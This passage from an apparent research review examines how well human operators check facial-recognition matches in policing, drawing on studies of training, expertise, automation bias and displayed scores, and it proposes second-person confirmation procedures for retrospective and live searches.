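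White and colleagues (2015) conclude that human error could halve the accuracy that benchmark tests report for the software. This is reasonable for searches in which the right person is on the list. The Cognitec version they used put the right person in the top eight about 90 per cent of the time in a US benchmark, and a reviewer who then found that person half the time would reduce the combined rate to about 45 per cent. The conclusion fits less well when the right person is absent, because there is then no correct face for the software to put in the top eight.

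The experiment also cannot provide an error rate for a passport office or a police force. Participants picked a stranger from roughly half of the lists that did not contain the applicant. By one estimate, only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so staff who made false matches as often as the participants did would make about 200 of them in checking 400 applications. Staff who know that fraud is rare presumably answer "not there" much more readily, which would reduce false matches and increase missed ones. Police operators running retrospective searches may do the same, since few searches lead to a useful match.

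In live search, false matches can instead be rare, as they were among London's alerts. White and colleagues (2015) cite laboratory studies of identity checks in which people became worse at detecting false photographs when only one in ten was false.

An operator may also see the software's ranking and have more time than the participants did. The researchers hid the ranking by shuffling the faces, and in the second experiment they allowed 18 seconds per list. The time limit probably did not cause the low scores, since the students in the first experiment had no limit and did no better. But those students took only about ten seconds per list, and an investigator who spent much longer might do better.

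### Experience, short courses and mentoring

Staff with longer service did no better in either passport study, although scores among the officers who checked candidate lists ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice* also reports no benefit from length of service among notaries and bank tellers, who check identity documents every week but matched faces no better than students.

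Employers usually respond to the problem with a training course. Towler, Kemp and colleagues reviewed eleven courses used by police, passport and border agencies, and tested four of them (*Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, 2019). All eleven taught trainees to compare faces feature by feature, but fewer than half mentioned that matching unfamiliar faces is difficult.

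Students did not improve after either of two one-hour online courses. Nor did 204 Australian government staff after a half-day course, although 93 per cent of them believed they had. That belief could do harm if it makes an operator less willing to doubt a match. A three-day course for 32 police officers and civilian staff in the UK had a small effect, and their scores on a version of the Glasgow test rose to 93 per cent. But the course made no difference on pictures typical of real police cases. They scored 72 per cent on these afterwards, compared with 71 per cent for students who had taken a course already known not to work.

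Facial examiners receive longer training, and senior colleagues mentor them and tell them when they are wrong. In the candidate-list experiment, they picked the wrong face less often than everyone else but missed the right person about as often. For a suspect, avoiding false matches is the more useful skill.

However, mentoring may not be the cause. People who are good with faces may be more likely to apply for the job or stay in it, and *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested only seven examiners, whose office had not formally selected them for ability. Towler and colleagues (2019) found that turning photographs upside down makes matching harder for everyone, but reduces examiners' accuracy less than novices'. Natural talent explains this difference less well, and it suggests that examiners have learned to compare separate features. A general talent for comparing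 images may also contribute. *Jack of all trades, master of one*, a study of 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners, found that they were best in their own field but also beat novices outside it.

Super-recognisers are people with exceptional natural ability at identifying faces. The ability appears to be strongly heritable. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave seven super-recognisers the candidate-list test. The super-recognisers averaged 76 per cent and the examiners 69 per cent, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The same study compared 37 super-recognisers with 16 examiners and 106 novices on a European proficiency test of 20 difficult pairs.

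| Test | Untrained people | Passport officers | Facial examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow test, 40 pairs | 81 | 79 | – | – |
| Candidate lists of eight faces | 48 | 48 | 69 | 76 |
| Pairs showing face and body | 82 | – | 90 | 97 |
| European proficiency test | 76 | – | 91 | 88 |

The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers. In the last row, participants rated each pair on a scale from different people to the same person, and the figure is the percentage chance that they rated a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair. Guessing would give 50.

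The examiners and super-recognisers reached similar scores in different ways. Examiners took an average of 8.7 hours over the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes per pair, while super-recognisers took about three minutes per pair. Examiners called nearly 10 per cent of comparisons inconclusive, and super-recognisers hardly any. Many of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person. No examiner made an error of this kind, though the test contained only seven different-person pairs.

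Examiners and super-recognisers therefore confirm matches differently, and a police force that wants to avoid arresting the wrong person has reason to prefer an examiner. But the examiner's method is too slow for a whole candidate list. Naser and colleagues report that the Italian police system always returns 50 candidates. At 26 minutes each, checking them all would take nearly 22 hours, so someone would first have to shorten the list with a quicker look.

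*Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026) reports a test of Berlin police officers that used authentic police images. The tests in the table did not use material from real police searches. The wrong faces in the Berlin test were ones that a face recognition algorithm had mistaken for the right person, so it measured how well officers avoid the software's errors. The 68 officers whom standard laboratory tests classed as super-recognisers did better than the other 202 on all five parts of the test. Their advantage was moderate on some parts and large on the hardest one.

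The laboratory tests also missed some officers who did very well on the police images, so a force that chose its operators by those tests alone would have passed over some of its best candidates. The results are a poor guide to the average officer, because the researchers invited the whole force of nearly 18,000 and analysed the 270 volunteers who finished every test. Ramon also helped to develop the Berlin test and advises the Berlin police.

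Police forces have better evidence for testing people before giving them the job than for sending them on a short course. Testing can make use of existing differences in ability, which are large. White and colleagues (2014) found that some people made no mistakes on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent, while others scored below 70 per cent.

### Faces of other ethnic groups

People match faces of their own ethnic group more accurately than those of others. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, confirmed this and also found that people who are good with own-race faces are usually good with other-race faces. Selecting operators for general ability should therefore help with both. Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021), in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, found that knowing a face improved performance several times more than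 sharing the person's race did, and that participants overestimated how much race affected other people's performance.

The pattern reversed in the Australian experiment, where participants judged 52 per cent of lists correctly for non-Caucasian applicants and 48 per cent for Caucasian ones. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had far more Caucasian faces to choose from and may have found closer lookalikes. The researchers had not designed the experiment to test ethnicity, and they offer this only as a possible explanation.

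These results matter because the Home Office relies on operators to remove the false matches that its software produces more often for some groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software made false matches about a hundred times as often for Black women as for White women. If operators rejected three-quarters of the false matches in both groups, both rates would fall to a quarter of their original level, but Black women would still be about a hundred times as likely as White women to be falsely matched in each search.

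Operators would narrow that ratio only if they were better at rejecting false matches of Black women than of White women. A White operator who finds Black faces harder to compare would widen it. However, some strangers whom the software confuses may look quite different to a person, and if that happens more often with Black women, human checks would narrow the ratio. The Australian result shows that such a difference can occur, but it comes from passport photographs and is not specific to Black women or police operators.

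### Blurred pictures and short looks

A CCTV still gives the operator less information about a face than a passport photograph does. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, even professional examiners have had error rates of about 30 per cent in simulated searches, using better pictures than most investigators have. Real probe images are often blurred or badly lit, or show only part of the face. Many agencies also don't require the people who run their searches to be trained in comparing faces.

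Blurring removes the details examiners depend on. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) showed 27 specialists from US federal agencies two faces and a third that was completely covered. The specialists uncovered the third face one feature at a time until they could say which of the two people it showed. They often needed only one or two features, and they strongly preferred to see the ears.

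A hood, long hair or a low-resolution camera can obscure an ear. The task was also easier than an operator's because one of the two people was always the right one, so a specialist only had to choose the better match. An operator's list may contain only strangers, and choosing the best face from such a list produces a false match.

Time matters most in live search, where the person in the alert is walking away. Towler and colleagues (2023) compared examiners, super-recognisers and students on pairs of faces shown for either 2 or 30 seconds. Examiners did better than students when they had 30 seconds but not when they had 2, whereas super-recognisers were well ahead even at 2 seconds. A force that puts a trained examiner in the van and expects a decision within a couple of seconds may therefore gain nothing from the training.

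*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people become considerably worse at noticing that two faces belong to different people when they have to hurry, and also over a single long session. In the experiments in *Face matching in a long task*, neither enforced rest nor moving to another desk stopped the decline.

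## How a displayed score changes the operator's judgement

Most participants in the experiments described so far saw only faces. An operator at work also sees an alert or a ranked list, often with a similarity score beside each face. This information could help, because good software now matches faces better than most people do, but it could also lead the operator to repeat the software's mistakes.

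### Four effects that look like over-trust

At least four different effects could lead an operator to confirm a false match that had a high score, though the error is usually explained as too much trust in the machine. A remedy for one effect may do nothing about the others.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers both following a machine's wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator might confirm a stranger at the top of a candidate list, or pass over the wanted man because the software ranked him 40th.

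People can also become more willing to answer "same person", even about pairs for which the machine has given no result. Or they may look for features that support the proposed match, giving a similar nose much more weight than a different ear. Finally, they may miss errors because errors are rare. Someone who has just seen 200 correct alerts has reason to expect the next one to be correct.

| Effect | Result that would reveal it |
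|---|---|
| Automation bias | People follow a wrong answer more often when they think it came from a machine, or they examine the faces less carefully |
| General shift towards "same person" | People confirm more true matches and more false ones, including on pairs without a machine's answer |
| Seeking supporting features | People see the same two faces as more alike when a randomly assigned score is higher |
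| Missing rare errors | People confirm a larger share of the false matches when false matches are less common, even without a machine |

These tests do not fully isolate the score's effect on how people see the faces. Someone who sees a score of 98 may rate two faces as very similar because the number seems to be good evidence, even if the faces look no more alike to them.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, provides two measurements that help to separate the effects. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that someone calls "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, with 50 per cent at zero.

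d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A person with a higher d′ is better at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion, c, measures how much resemblance the person requires before answering "same", so someone with a lower c answers "same" more readily. If a machine's answer distracted people from the faces, d′ should fall, but if it only made them more willing to answer "same", c should fall and d′ should not change.

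### Right and wrong labels

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes an experiment modelled on the electronic passport gates at airports. Thirty students compared 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all the labels.

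| Label | Correct on same-person pairs | Correct on different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 81% | 69% |
| Unresolved | 76% | 63% |
| Wrong | 72% | 61% |

The labels still influenced the students slightly. Accuracy was reliably higher with right labels than with wrong ones, but neither differed reliably from accuracy with the label "unresolved". The 61 per cent figure is also uncertain, because each student saw only three different-person pairs labelled "same". Wrong labels lowered accuracy again in two further experiments, including one in which the students had to check whether the labels were correct.

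A wrong "different" label also made the students less accurate, so they were following the particular answer they saw, and a general shift towards "same person" cannot explain all of the results. The researchers suggested that the labels had drawn attention away from the faces.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested that explanation with 343 volunteers in Maryland. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs on a seven-step scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. One group saw no labels. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and believed that the label came from either a computer or another human. For every pair, half of these volunteers saw "same person" and the other half saw "different people", regardless of the correct answer.

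| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

In the second row, z(0.72) is about 0.58 and z(0.25) about −0.67, so d′ is roughly 1.25 and c roughly 0.05. The criterion differed clearly between the two labels, while the differences in d′ were small enough to be due to chance. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels did not distract people from the faces. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because d′ was lowest with the "same person" label and an experiment of this size could have missed a small drop.

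The label moved people's average answer by about 0.4 of a step. Near the middle of the scale, it shifted their criterion by the equivalent of a full step, enough to change an answer from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person".

The supposed source of the answer made almost no difference. Volunteers made more false matches with a "same person" label than with a "different people" label, by 8.7 percentage points when the label was attributed to a computer and 8.3 points when it was attributed to a human. Yet 18 per cent of those asked distrusted other people's ability to identify someone, and only 8 per cent distrusted a computer's. If the volunteers had been especially deferential to machines, the difference between the two effects should have been larger. They seem to have treated any earlier answer as evidence. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*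 reports a similar result with an answer attributed to a fictional super-recogniser. The answer swayed the participants, and those who were better at recognising faces resisted it no better than the rest.

A watch-list system reports only matches, so its operators are like the volunteers who saw the label "same person". That label produced about six more false matches per 100 different-person pairs than no label did, and two more true matches per 100 same-person pairs. The extra false matches matter, but most of the false matches made with the label would have occurred without it.

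### Overruling a machine that is right

The labels in these experiments were wrong far more often than good software is. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people a more accurate assistant. In five experiments, participants judged 84 pairs on their own and then another 84, some of them with the computer's answer shown on screen. The answers came from a real neural network that had classified all 168 pairs correctly. To introduce errors, the researchers reversed the network's answers on the pairs closest to its threshold in most of the experiments.

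| What the computer showed | Computer alone | People before help | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Answer, less accurate system | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Answer, system barely better than guessing | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

In the first row, the computer was wrong about two of the 84 pairs, and the participants knew how accurate it was. If they had copied every answer, they would have made two mistakes, but they made about 14 on average. At most two of those could have come from following the computer's wrong answers, so they must have overruled it at least about 12 times on average when it was right.

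Participants often failed to correct the computer's errors. In the two cases where the computer called different people "same", accuracy fell by an average of 15 percentage points compared with unaided judgements of the same pairs. It fell by only 3 points among participants who never had help. In another experiment, the researchers put the computer's errors on the easiest pairs, which more than 89 per cent of people had judged correctly, and participants still left many of those errors uncorrected.

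Yet participants did not follow the computer blindly. Their accuracy hardly changed with the system in the last row, which was wrong almost half the time. If they had deferred to it, their accuracy would have fallen towards 55 per cent. A repeat of the experiment had the same result, even though the researchers had told participants only that the system would be right on "most" trials.

Trust explains some of the differences between people. With a simulated system that is right 95 per cent of the time, people who trust automation more than their own judgement gain more from its help, but on average even they are less accurate than the system alone. A few people reach 100 per cent by accepting every correct answer and rejecting every wrong one. Working with faces professionally does not seem to give people this skill, because professionals, like novices, do worse when the system's advice is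 wrong.

When an operator in a police search overrules a correct alert, the police miss a match. Scepticism spares innocent people if the operator also rejects false alerts, but an operator who cannot tell correct alerts from false ones can reject more strangers only by rejecting more wanted people too. Telling operators to be more suspicious of the machine raises c, the threshold for accepting a match, but does not improve d′, the ability to tell correct alerts from false ones.

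### When false matches are rare

In most of these tests, false matches made up half of the pairs that participants had to judge as the same person or different people, but they can be far rarer at work. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, in which participants missed 25 per cent of the false matches when these made up half of the pairs, and nearly 50 per cent when they made up only one pair in ten.

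Mueller and colleagues then studied how people judge faces when mismatches are rare and software helps them. Participants in London judged 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of which showed different people. They knew that about one pair in ten was a mismatch and that the software had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests. They judged each pair without help, then again after seeing the software's output. For 54 people the output was a similarity score between 0 and 1, with the threshold at 0.5, while 56 others saw only "match" or "mismatch".

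Both kinds of output improved d′ by about the same amount. But the people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were readier to say "same", and they made more errors on mismatched pairs. They were readier to say "same" even when first judging a pair, before the software's answer appeared, which is perhaps the clearest sign in this field of a general shift. The habit developed within the first 40 pairs.

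However, the shift may be due more to the rarity of mismatches than to the software. A separate group of 111 people judged the same faces without being told about any software. People who saw "match" or "mismatch" were not significantly more inclined to say "same" than this group, while people who saw scores were significantly less inclined to. This suggests that rare mismatches would have made people more inclined to say "same" anyway, and that seeing scores reduced this tendency. The comparison is loose because the 111 people rated the similarity of every pair before deciding whether it matched.

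Participants who saw the scores also used them sensibly, moving their confidence much further towards the software's answer when a score was far from the threshold than when it was close. Those who didn't see the scores adjusted their confidence by about the same amount in both cases. For this reason the researchers recommend showing operators the score.

Their software made no mistakes on these faces, though, so no participant saw a high score beside photos of two different people. The experiment shows that people can make good use of accurate scores, but it cannot show what happens when a score is misleading. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that the threshold fell at 0.5 and explained the scale to every participant, which vendors are not obliged to do for the police.

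The people who saw no scores filled in a ten-item questionnaire about trust in AI, but their answers did not predict how closely they had followed the software. This fits poorly with the evidence that more trusting people gain more, and may mean that general attitudes to AI matter less than how people rate the software against themselves.

### Random scores and the top of the list

A test of whether a misleading score changes what people see needs scores that are unrelated to the faces. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports such a test, in which 149 people compared a man in a surveillance picture with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The candidates were shown with "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, and the faces appeared in random order.

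On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the similarity of the candidate with a displayed score of 98 at 4.21 on average, the one with 90 at 3.58 and the one with 84 at 3.20. The effect disappeared when they had to say who had committed the crime. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 34.5 per cent chose the candidate with 98, 31.8 per cent the one with 90 and 33.6 per cent the one with 84.

The higher ratings could mean that people looked for features to support a high score, or that they treated the score itself as evidence. People may also have favoured whoever came first, since the first candidate always had the score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. Many may have paid little attention to the numbers, since only 14 per cent made fewer than two errors in a six-item check on what they had seen.

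A short biography had more effect than a score. In a second task, the same people saw three candidates with randomly assigned histories, and 51 per cent of those who picked somebody chose the man with a history of similar crimes. About a quarter chose each of the others, although one of them, according to his history, was in prison when the crime took place. The researchers caution that the faces in this task were Black and those in the score task were White, so the tasks differed in more than the kind of information shown. Still, the result is relevant to live search, where the alert may show the operator why someone is on the watch list.

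Fingerprint examiners also work with ranked lists. For *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror and colleagues (2012) reordered the lists produced by fingerprint software before 23 examiners saw them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one. Because these were trained specialists who believed they were doing ordinary casework, the study is stronger evidence about working operators than most of the face experiments. It also shows that removing the scores from a list would leave part of the problem in place, because the order also affects judgement.

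### High scores and harder faces

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found that people who never saw a similarity score still confirmed more false matches when the score was high than when it was low. If a police force finds the same pattern in its records, that does not by itself show that displaying the scores misled its operators.

In one study, 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs of faces, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. Four commercial algorithms had rated the different-person pairs as alike, and researchers grouped these pairs by how rarely strangers score that high. In the lowest band, which strangers reach between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 comparisons, volunteers called 8.5 per cent of the different-person pairs "same". In the highest band, between once in 100,000 and once in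 a million, the figure was 21 per cent. People whom the software rates as very similar also tend to look similar to a human.

The choice of algorithm also affected volunteers' judgement, although all four were about equally accurate. In the highest band, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from one algorithm as from another. A force that compares products only by their error rates would miss this difference.

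These results are not a reason to lower the threshold. Pairs of strangers score in the highest band about a hundredth as often as in the lowest, though volunteers accepted those in the highest band as matches about two and a half times as often. Together, these rates imply roughly one-fortieth as many false matches after the human check. This figure is rough because the researchers used the highest-scoring pairs in each band and photographs much better than a CCTV still. But it shows that the system as a whole can become safer even when operators catch a smaller share of errors.

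The result also limits what researchers can learn from operational records, because separating the effect of a displayed score from the effect of resemblance requires an experiment that shows the same faces with different scores.

### Are scores of 70 to 90 per cent especially misleading?

One claim is that operators over-trust scores between 70 and 90 per cent in particular. The reasoning is plausible. People know numbers of this size from exam marks and probabilities, so they read 85 per cent as a good result or a very likely match, even though it may be neither. Operators would tend to doubt a score of 40, and their trust in a score of 99 would be justified on many systems, so the risk of misplaced trust would be greatest in between.

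Limited evidence suggests that higher scores sway people more than scores in this range do, contrary to one possible reading of the claim. Random scores raised similarity ratings most at 98, and participants who saw genuine scores changed their confidence more as the score rose above the threshold.

It could also mean that the gap between how often operators confirm a match and how often the match is right is widest in this range. Whether it is depends on the software and on who is in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's results for the Cognitec software can be used to calculate how often the top candidate at a given score is the right person.

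| Score | Right, if half of searches are for people in the database | Right, if one search in 50 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 39% | 1.3% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 96% | 36% |

An operator who reads 0.72 as a 72 per cent chance is badly wrong in either column. One who reads 0.88 as an 88 per cent chance is a little too cautious in the first column and much too confident in the second. Even on one product, with good photographs, matches go from nearly all wrong to nearly all right within the range from 70 to 90. The range has no meaning on Idemia's scale, because scores there run into the thousands.

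A proper test would show many people the same pairs of faces, with scores assigned at random from perhaps 50 to 99 and no scores for a comparison group. If the claim is right, the extra false matches should peak somewhere between 70 and 90 and decline above that. None of the experiments described above was designed this way. The one with random scores used none below 84, and the one with a full range used genuine scores, which were higher when the faces were more alike. The claim is therefore still a conjecture. An arrest that followed an 85 per cent match is consistent with it, but does not show that the officers would have been more careful with a 95.

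Delhi Police appears to have adopted a threshold in this range. In 2022 the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, published the force's answers to right-to-information requests. According to those answers, the force treats a match above 80 per cent as positive and one below 80 per cent as a false positive, which needs corroboration before officers pursue it. This is an organisation's decision to use the score in place of the operator's judgement, not evidence that individual operators trust such scores too much. The force also seems to require corroboration only below 80 per cent, although a search of a large database can return a lookalike with a higher score.

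### Operators in London's early trials

The experiments took place in laboratories or online, and most participants were not police officers. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched real operators for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They analysed 42 alerts from six trials and could verify only eight as correct matches.

The operators rejected 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 were the wrong person and eight the right one.

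Nobody checked the 16 people whose alerts the operators rejected, so some of them may have been on the watch list. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the operators caught only 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53 per cent. They did not accept every match the software reported, yet nearly two-thirds of the people officers stopped had been misidentified.

The rarity of false alerts cannot explain these errors, because at least a third of the alerts were false. The errors could come from automation bias, a readiness to answer "same", a search for features that support a match, or the ordinary difficulty of comparing a stranger's face with a photograph while the stranger walks away. The figures can't separate these explanations, because there was no comparison group of operators who judged the same faces without an alert. They also come from only a few dozen alerts and from much older software than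 London uses now. Today's operators see far fewer false alerts, so they may be worse at catching them.

*"Assisted" Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2021) draws on the London trials and others in South Wales. It uses "assisted" rather than "automated" because officers still decide what to do about an alert. It argues that officers' discretion shapes what the technology achieves, and that the technology also shapes whom officers regard as suspicious. This is hard to capture in an experiment where students compare pairs of photographs, because an officer who answers "same" may have colleagues down the street waiting to stop someone.

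### Hiding the score

The simplest way to keep a score from swaying the operator is to hide it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a strict version, in which the system hides the scores and any biographical details and shuffles the candidates. In a milder version, the operator records a decision before seeing the score and may then change that decision, but the system keeps both answers.

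The best argument for hiding the score, at least at first, is that it keeps the operator's judgement independent. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which combining separate human and machine judgements was more accurate than either alone. On average, people who saw the machine's answer before giving their own did not achieve this gain. Once the score has influenced the operator, his agreement with the software adds less evidence that the match is correct.

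Hiding the score permanently deprives operators of real information, and the participants in London who saw it were more cautious than those who saw only "match" or "mismatch". Shuffling the candidates has a greater drawback. An operator with 200 candidates in random order has to examine each one with equal care, and people get worse at noticing mismatches over a long session. In the original order, the right person is usually near the top.

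In live search, hiding the score also achieves less than it seems to, because the alert shows that the score was above the threshold. The alert therefore works like a "same person" label, and the volunteers in Maryland followed such labels without seeing any number. To keep operators from knowing the software's answer, the system would have to mix in pairs that it had not matched. For candidate lists, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* suggests a similar measure, which is to add faces of people who cannot be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If an operator picks one of them, the force knows that he has made a mistake. Planted faces would also make operators see false matches more often, which hiding the score does not do, but neither measure makes two similar strangers easier to tell apart.

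The milder version looks like the better choice for retrospective searches, where there is time for two decisions. It loses no information, and by recording both answers a force could learn how often the score changes its operators' minds and in which direction. Mueller and colleagues used much the same procedure in their experiment, and accuracy improved once participants had seen the software's output. But the separation was imperfect, since participants' first answers drifted towards "same" as they got used to the software's answers. These experiments have also not yet shown that the procedure protects against a high score on a false match, because Mueller's software made no errors and Carragher and Hancock's comparison of answers with and without scores included only two errors per person.

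## What counts as confirmation by a second person

Hiding the score can protect an operator's judgement, but one person still makes the decision. A police force or a shop can also require second-person confirmation, a rule that nobody acts on a match until two people have each confirmed it.

Some people in the debate over such rules call confirmation by a second person "dual recognition", but the term doesn't seem to be established and could also describe two computers recognising a face. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the European law that contains such a rule, calls it the "four-eyes rule".

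One test of a genuine second confirmer is whether the action would have been stopped if that person had compared the faces and said they didn't match. Many people who take part in a facial-recognition operation would fail it.

### Checks that resemble a second confirmation

An operator who checks an alert counts only as the first person, because software produced the alert. Official descriptions can make this one check sound like several. Written evidence on the UK Parliament website describes a police officer who judges whether an alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and then what action to take. One officer could make all three decisions after comparing the faces only once.

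A second algorithm can help, because it may give a low score to a lookalike that the first one ranked highly. But different algorithms can make the same mistake, as in NIST's test, where every algorithm returned the wrong sister. Agreement between two algorithms is also not confirmation by a second person, because no person has looked at the faces yet.

When supervisors sign off, they are often approving the operation rather than the match. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) govern live searches by Immigration Enforcement, currently run only at UK ports. A senior official has to authorise each deployment, a director can veto it, and a commander can stop it on the day. None of them has to look at the faces in an alert. A supervisor can be the second confirmer only if they compare the faces and are free to disagree.

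Corroborating evidence does not replace confirmation by a second person. Phone records that place a suspect near the crime support a match, but they don't show that anyone compared the faces properly.

### Who sees what, and when

A confirmation is blind if the second person knows neither the score nor the first person's answer, and informed if they know at least one of them. The difference matters because people follow each other's answers about as readily as a computer's, as the Maryland volunteers did.

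A colleague who reads the operator's notes can also catch his mistakes, such as a shadow he took for a scar. A force can get the benefits of both blind and informed confirmation by asking for her blind answer first and then showing her the notes.

Keeping the second confirmer blind to the operator's judgement is difficult when the two work in sequence. Usually the operator looks first and passes on only the matches he has confirmed, so his colleague knows his answer even if nobody mentions it. She also never sees the matches he rejected, so if he wrongly rejects a true match, she cannot correct the mistake.

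If the operator and a colleague work in parallel, both receive every alert and neither can infer the other's answer. This takes more work. If the software raises 100 alerts and the operator confirms 40, the two people make 140 judgements in sequence and 200 in parallel. A compromise is to send the colleague the 40 confirmed alerts mixed with 20 of the rejected ones, which makes 160 judgements. She still has reason to expect a match, since the operator confirmed two-thirds of the alerts she sees, but she can't be sure how the operator judged any particular one.

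In a retrospective search, the operator chooses one face from a long list. If his colleague sees only that face beside the probe image, she knows which one he chose, and her task is easier than his. He had to decide which of 50 people looked most like the man in the picture and whether the resemblance was good enough. She only has to decide whether one face is plausible, and a lookalike from a large database usually is. Showing her several faces from the list, without marking his choice, brings her task closer to his.

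Neither person needs to know the suspect's criminal record to compare faces, and in an earlier experiment, seeing a record swayed people's judgement. Both people need the best available pictures. If the police hold two custody photographs of the suspect, they could show one to each person, or show the second person both. A resemblance that depends on the lighting or angle of one photograph may disappear in the other.

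### Vetoes, disagreements and records

When a match requires two confirmations, either person can veto it. This prevents some false matches but causes some missed ones. How many of each depends on how often the two people make the same mistakes.

A veto is only useful if people are willing to use it. A constable who checks an inspector's match may find it awkward to disagree, especially if a suspect is about to leave the area. Blind answers also help with this, because the constable does not know whom he is contradicting. A third button for "cannot tell" means an unsure person does not have to guess, as long as the system treats it as a refusal to confirm.

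The rule also has to say what happens after a disagreement. If the organisation asks a third person, as many would, and that person says yes, two people have confirmed the match and the definition is met, even if the person who rejected it was right. The organisation could also ask five colleagues, get two confirmations and three rejections, and report only the confirmations. A careful rule therefore limits how many people the organisation may ask and requires the investigator to see every answer. The safest option is to treat the first disagreement as final unless somebody finds a better picture or other evidence.

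The record should contain each person's first answer, the time, the pictures they saw and whether they knew the score or each other's answer. It should list any later change of mind separately. The organisation can then count how often the second person disagrees. If the second person agrees 1,000 times in a row, the first operator may be excellent, or the second may be approving everything the first sends. Planting a few false matches would help the organisation tell these apart.

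An organisation also has to define the "action" that needs two confirmations. Stops and arrests clearly count, as does asking a customer to leave a shop. Keeping someone in view for a few seconds while a colleague looks at the pictures probably should not count, or the rule would be unworkable on a busy street.

### A careful procedure, with minutes and with seconds

Suppose detectives have a CCTV still of a burglar, and a search has returned 50 candidates. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the force has time for two proper comparisons. It could proceed as follows:

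1. The first operator goes through the candidates without seeing their scores. He picks one face or none and records which features persuaded him.
2. The software sends a colleague the still and six faces in random order. They include the first operator's choice and five others from the list. In some cases where he picked nobody, it sends her six faces anyway, so that receiving a case does not tell her that he found a match.
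3. She picks one face, answers "none" or answers "cannot tell". She does this before the two of them discuss the case.
4. Both then see the scores and each other's notes. Either may withdraw a confirmation, but neither may add one.
5. If both have confirmed the same face, the detective receives the name as a lead, along with both sets of notes. If they have not, the detective learns that the search produced no confirmed match.
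6. The detective looks for corroboration before arresting anyone.

In the fourth step, a low score or a colleague's remark about an ear may correct a false match, but a high score cannot turn the second confirmer's "none" into a confirmation. The force will therefore lose some true matches that the software got right and she got wrong. It may accept that loss when a false match could put an innocent person in a cell.

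Operators have only seconds to confirm a match during a live search. If two operators check the match one after the other and take five seconds each, a person walking at about 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres in that time and may disappear into a station. If the operators check at the same time, the person covers only seven metres.

In the fast version, two operators receive the alert at the same time on separate screens. Each sees the face from the video and the watch-list picture, but not the score, the reason for the listing or the other operator's answer. They press "same", "different" or "cannot tell". The system sends the pictures to officers on the street only if both press "same" within the time limit. Otherwise, the officers do not stop the person.

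An officer on the street then compares the watch-list picture with the person's actual face, which offers more detail than a video frame. This is a third confirmation, but the officer already knows about the reported match. The officer should be told that the system has reported a possible match, not that two colleagues have identified a wanted man. The person may then show a bank card or give a fingerprint that settles the question. In live search, this corroboration can prevent a wrongful arrest, but it usually comes too late to prevent a mistaken stop.

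This fast procedure is still imperfect because both operators know that the software reported a match and see the same two pictures. More time would help them most with the hardest faces, but the force would lose more of the people it is looking for.

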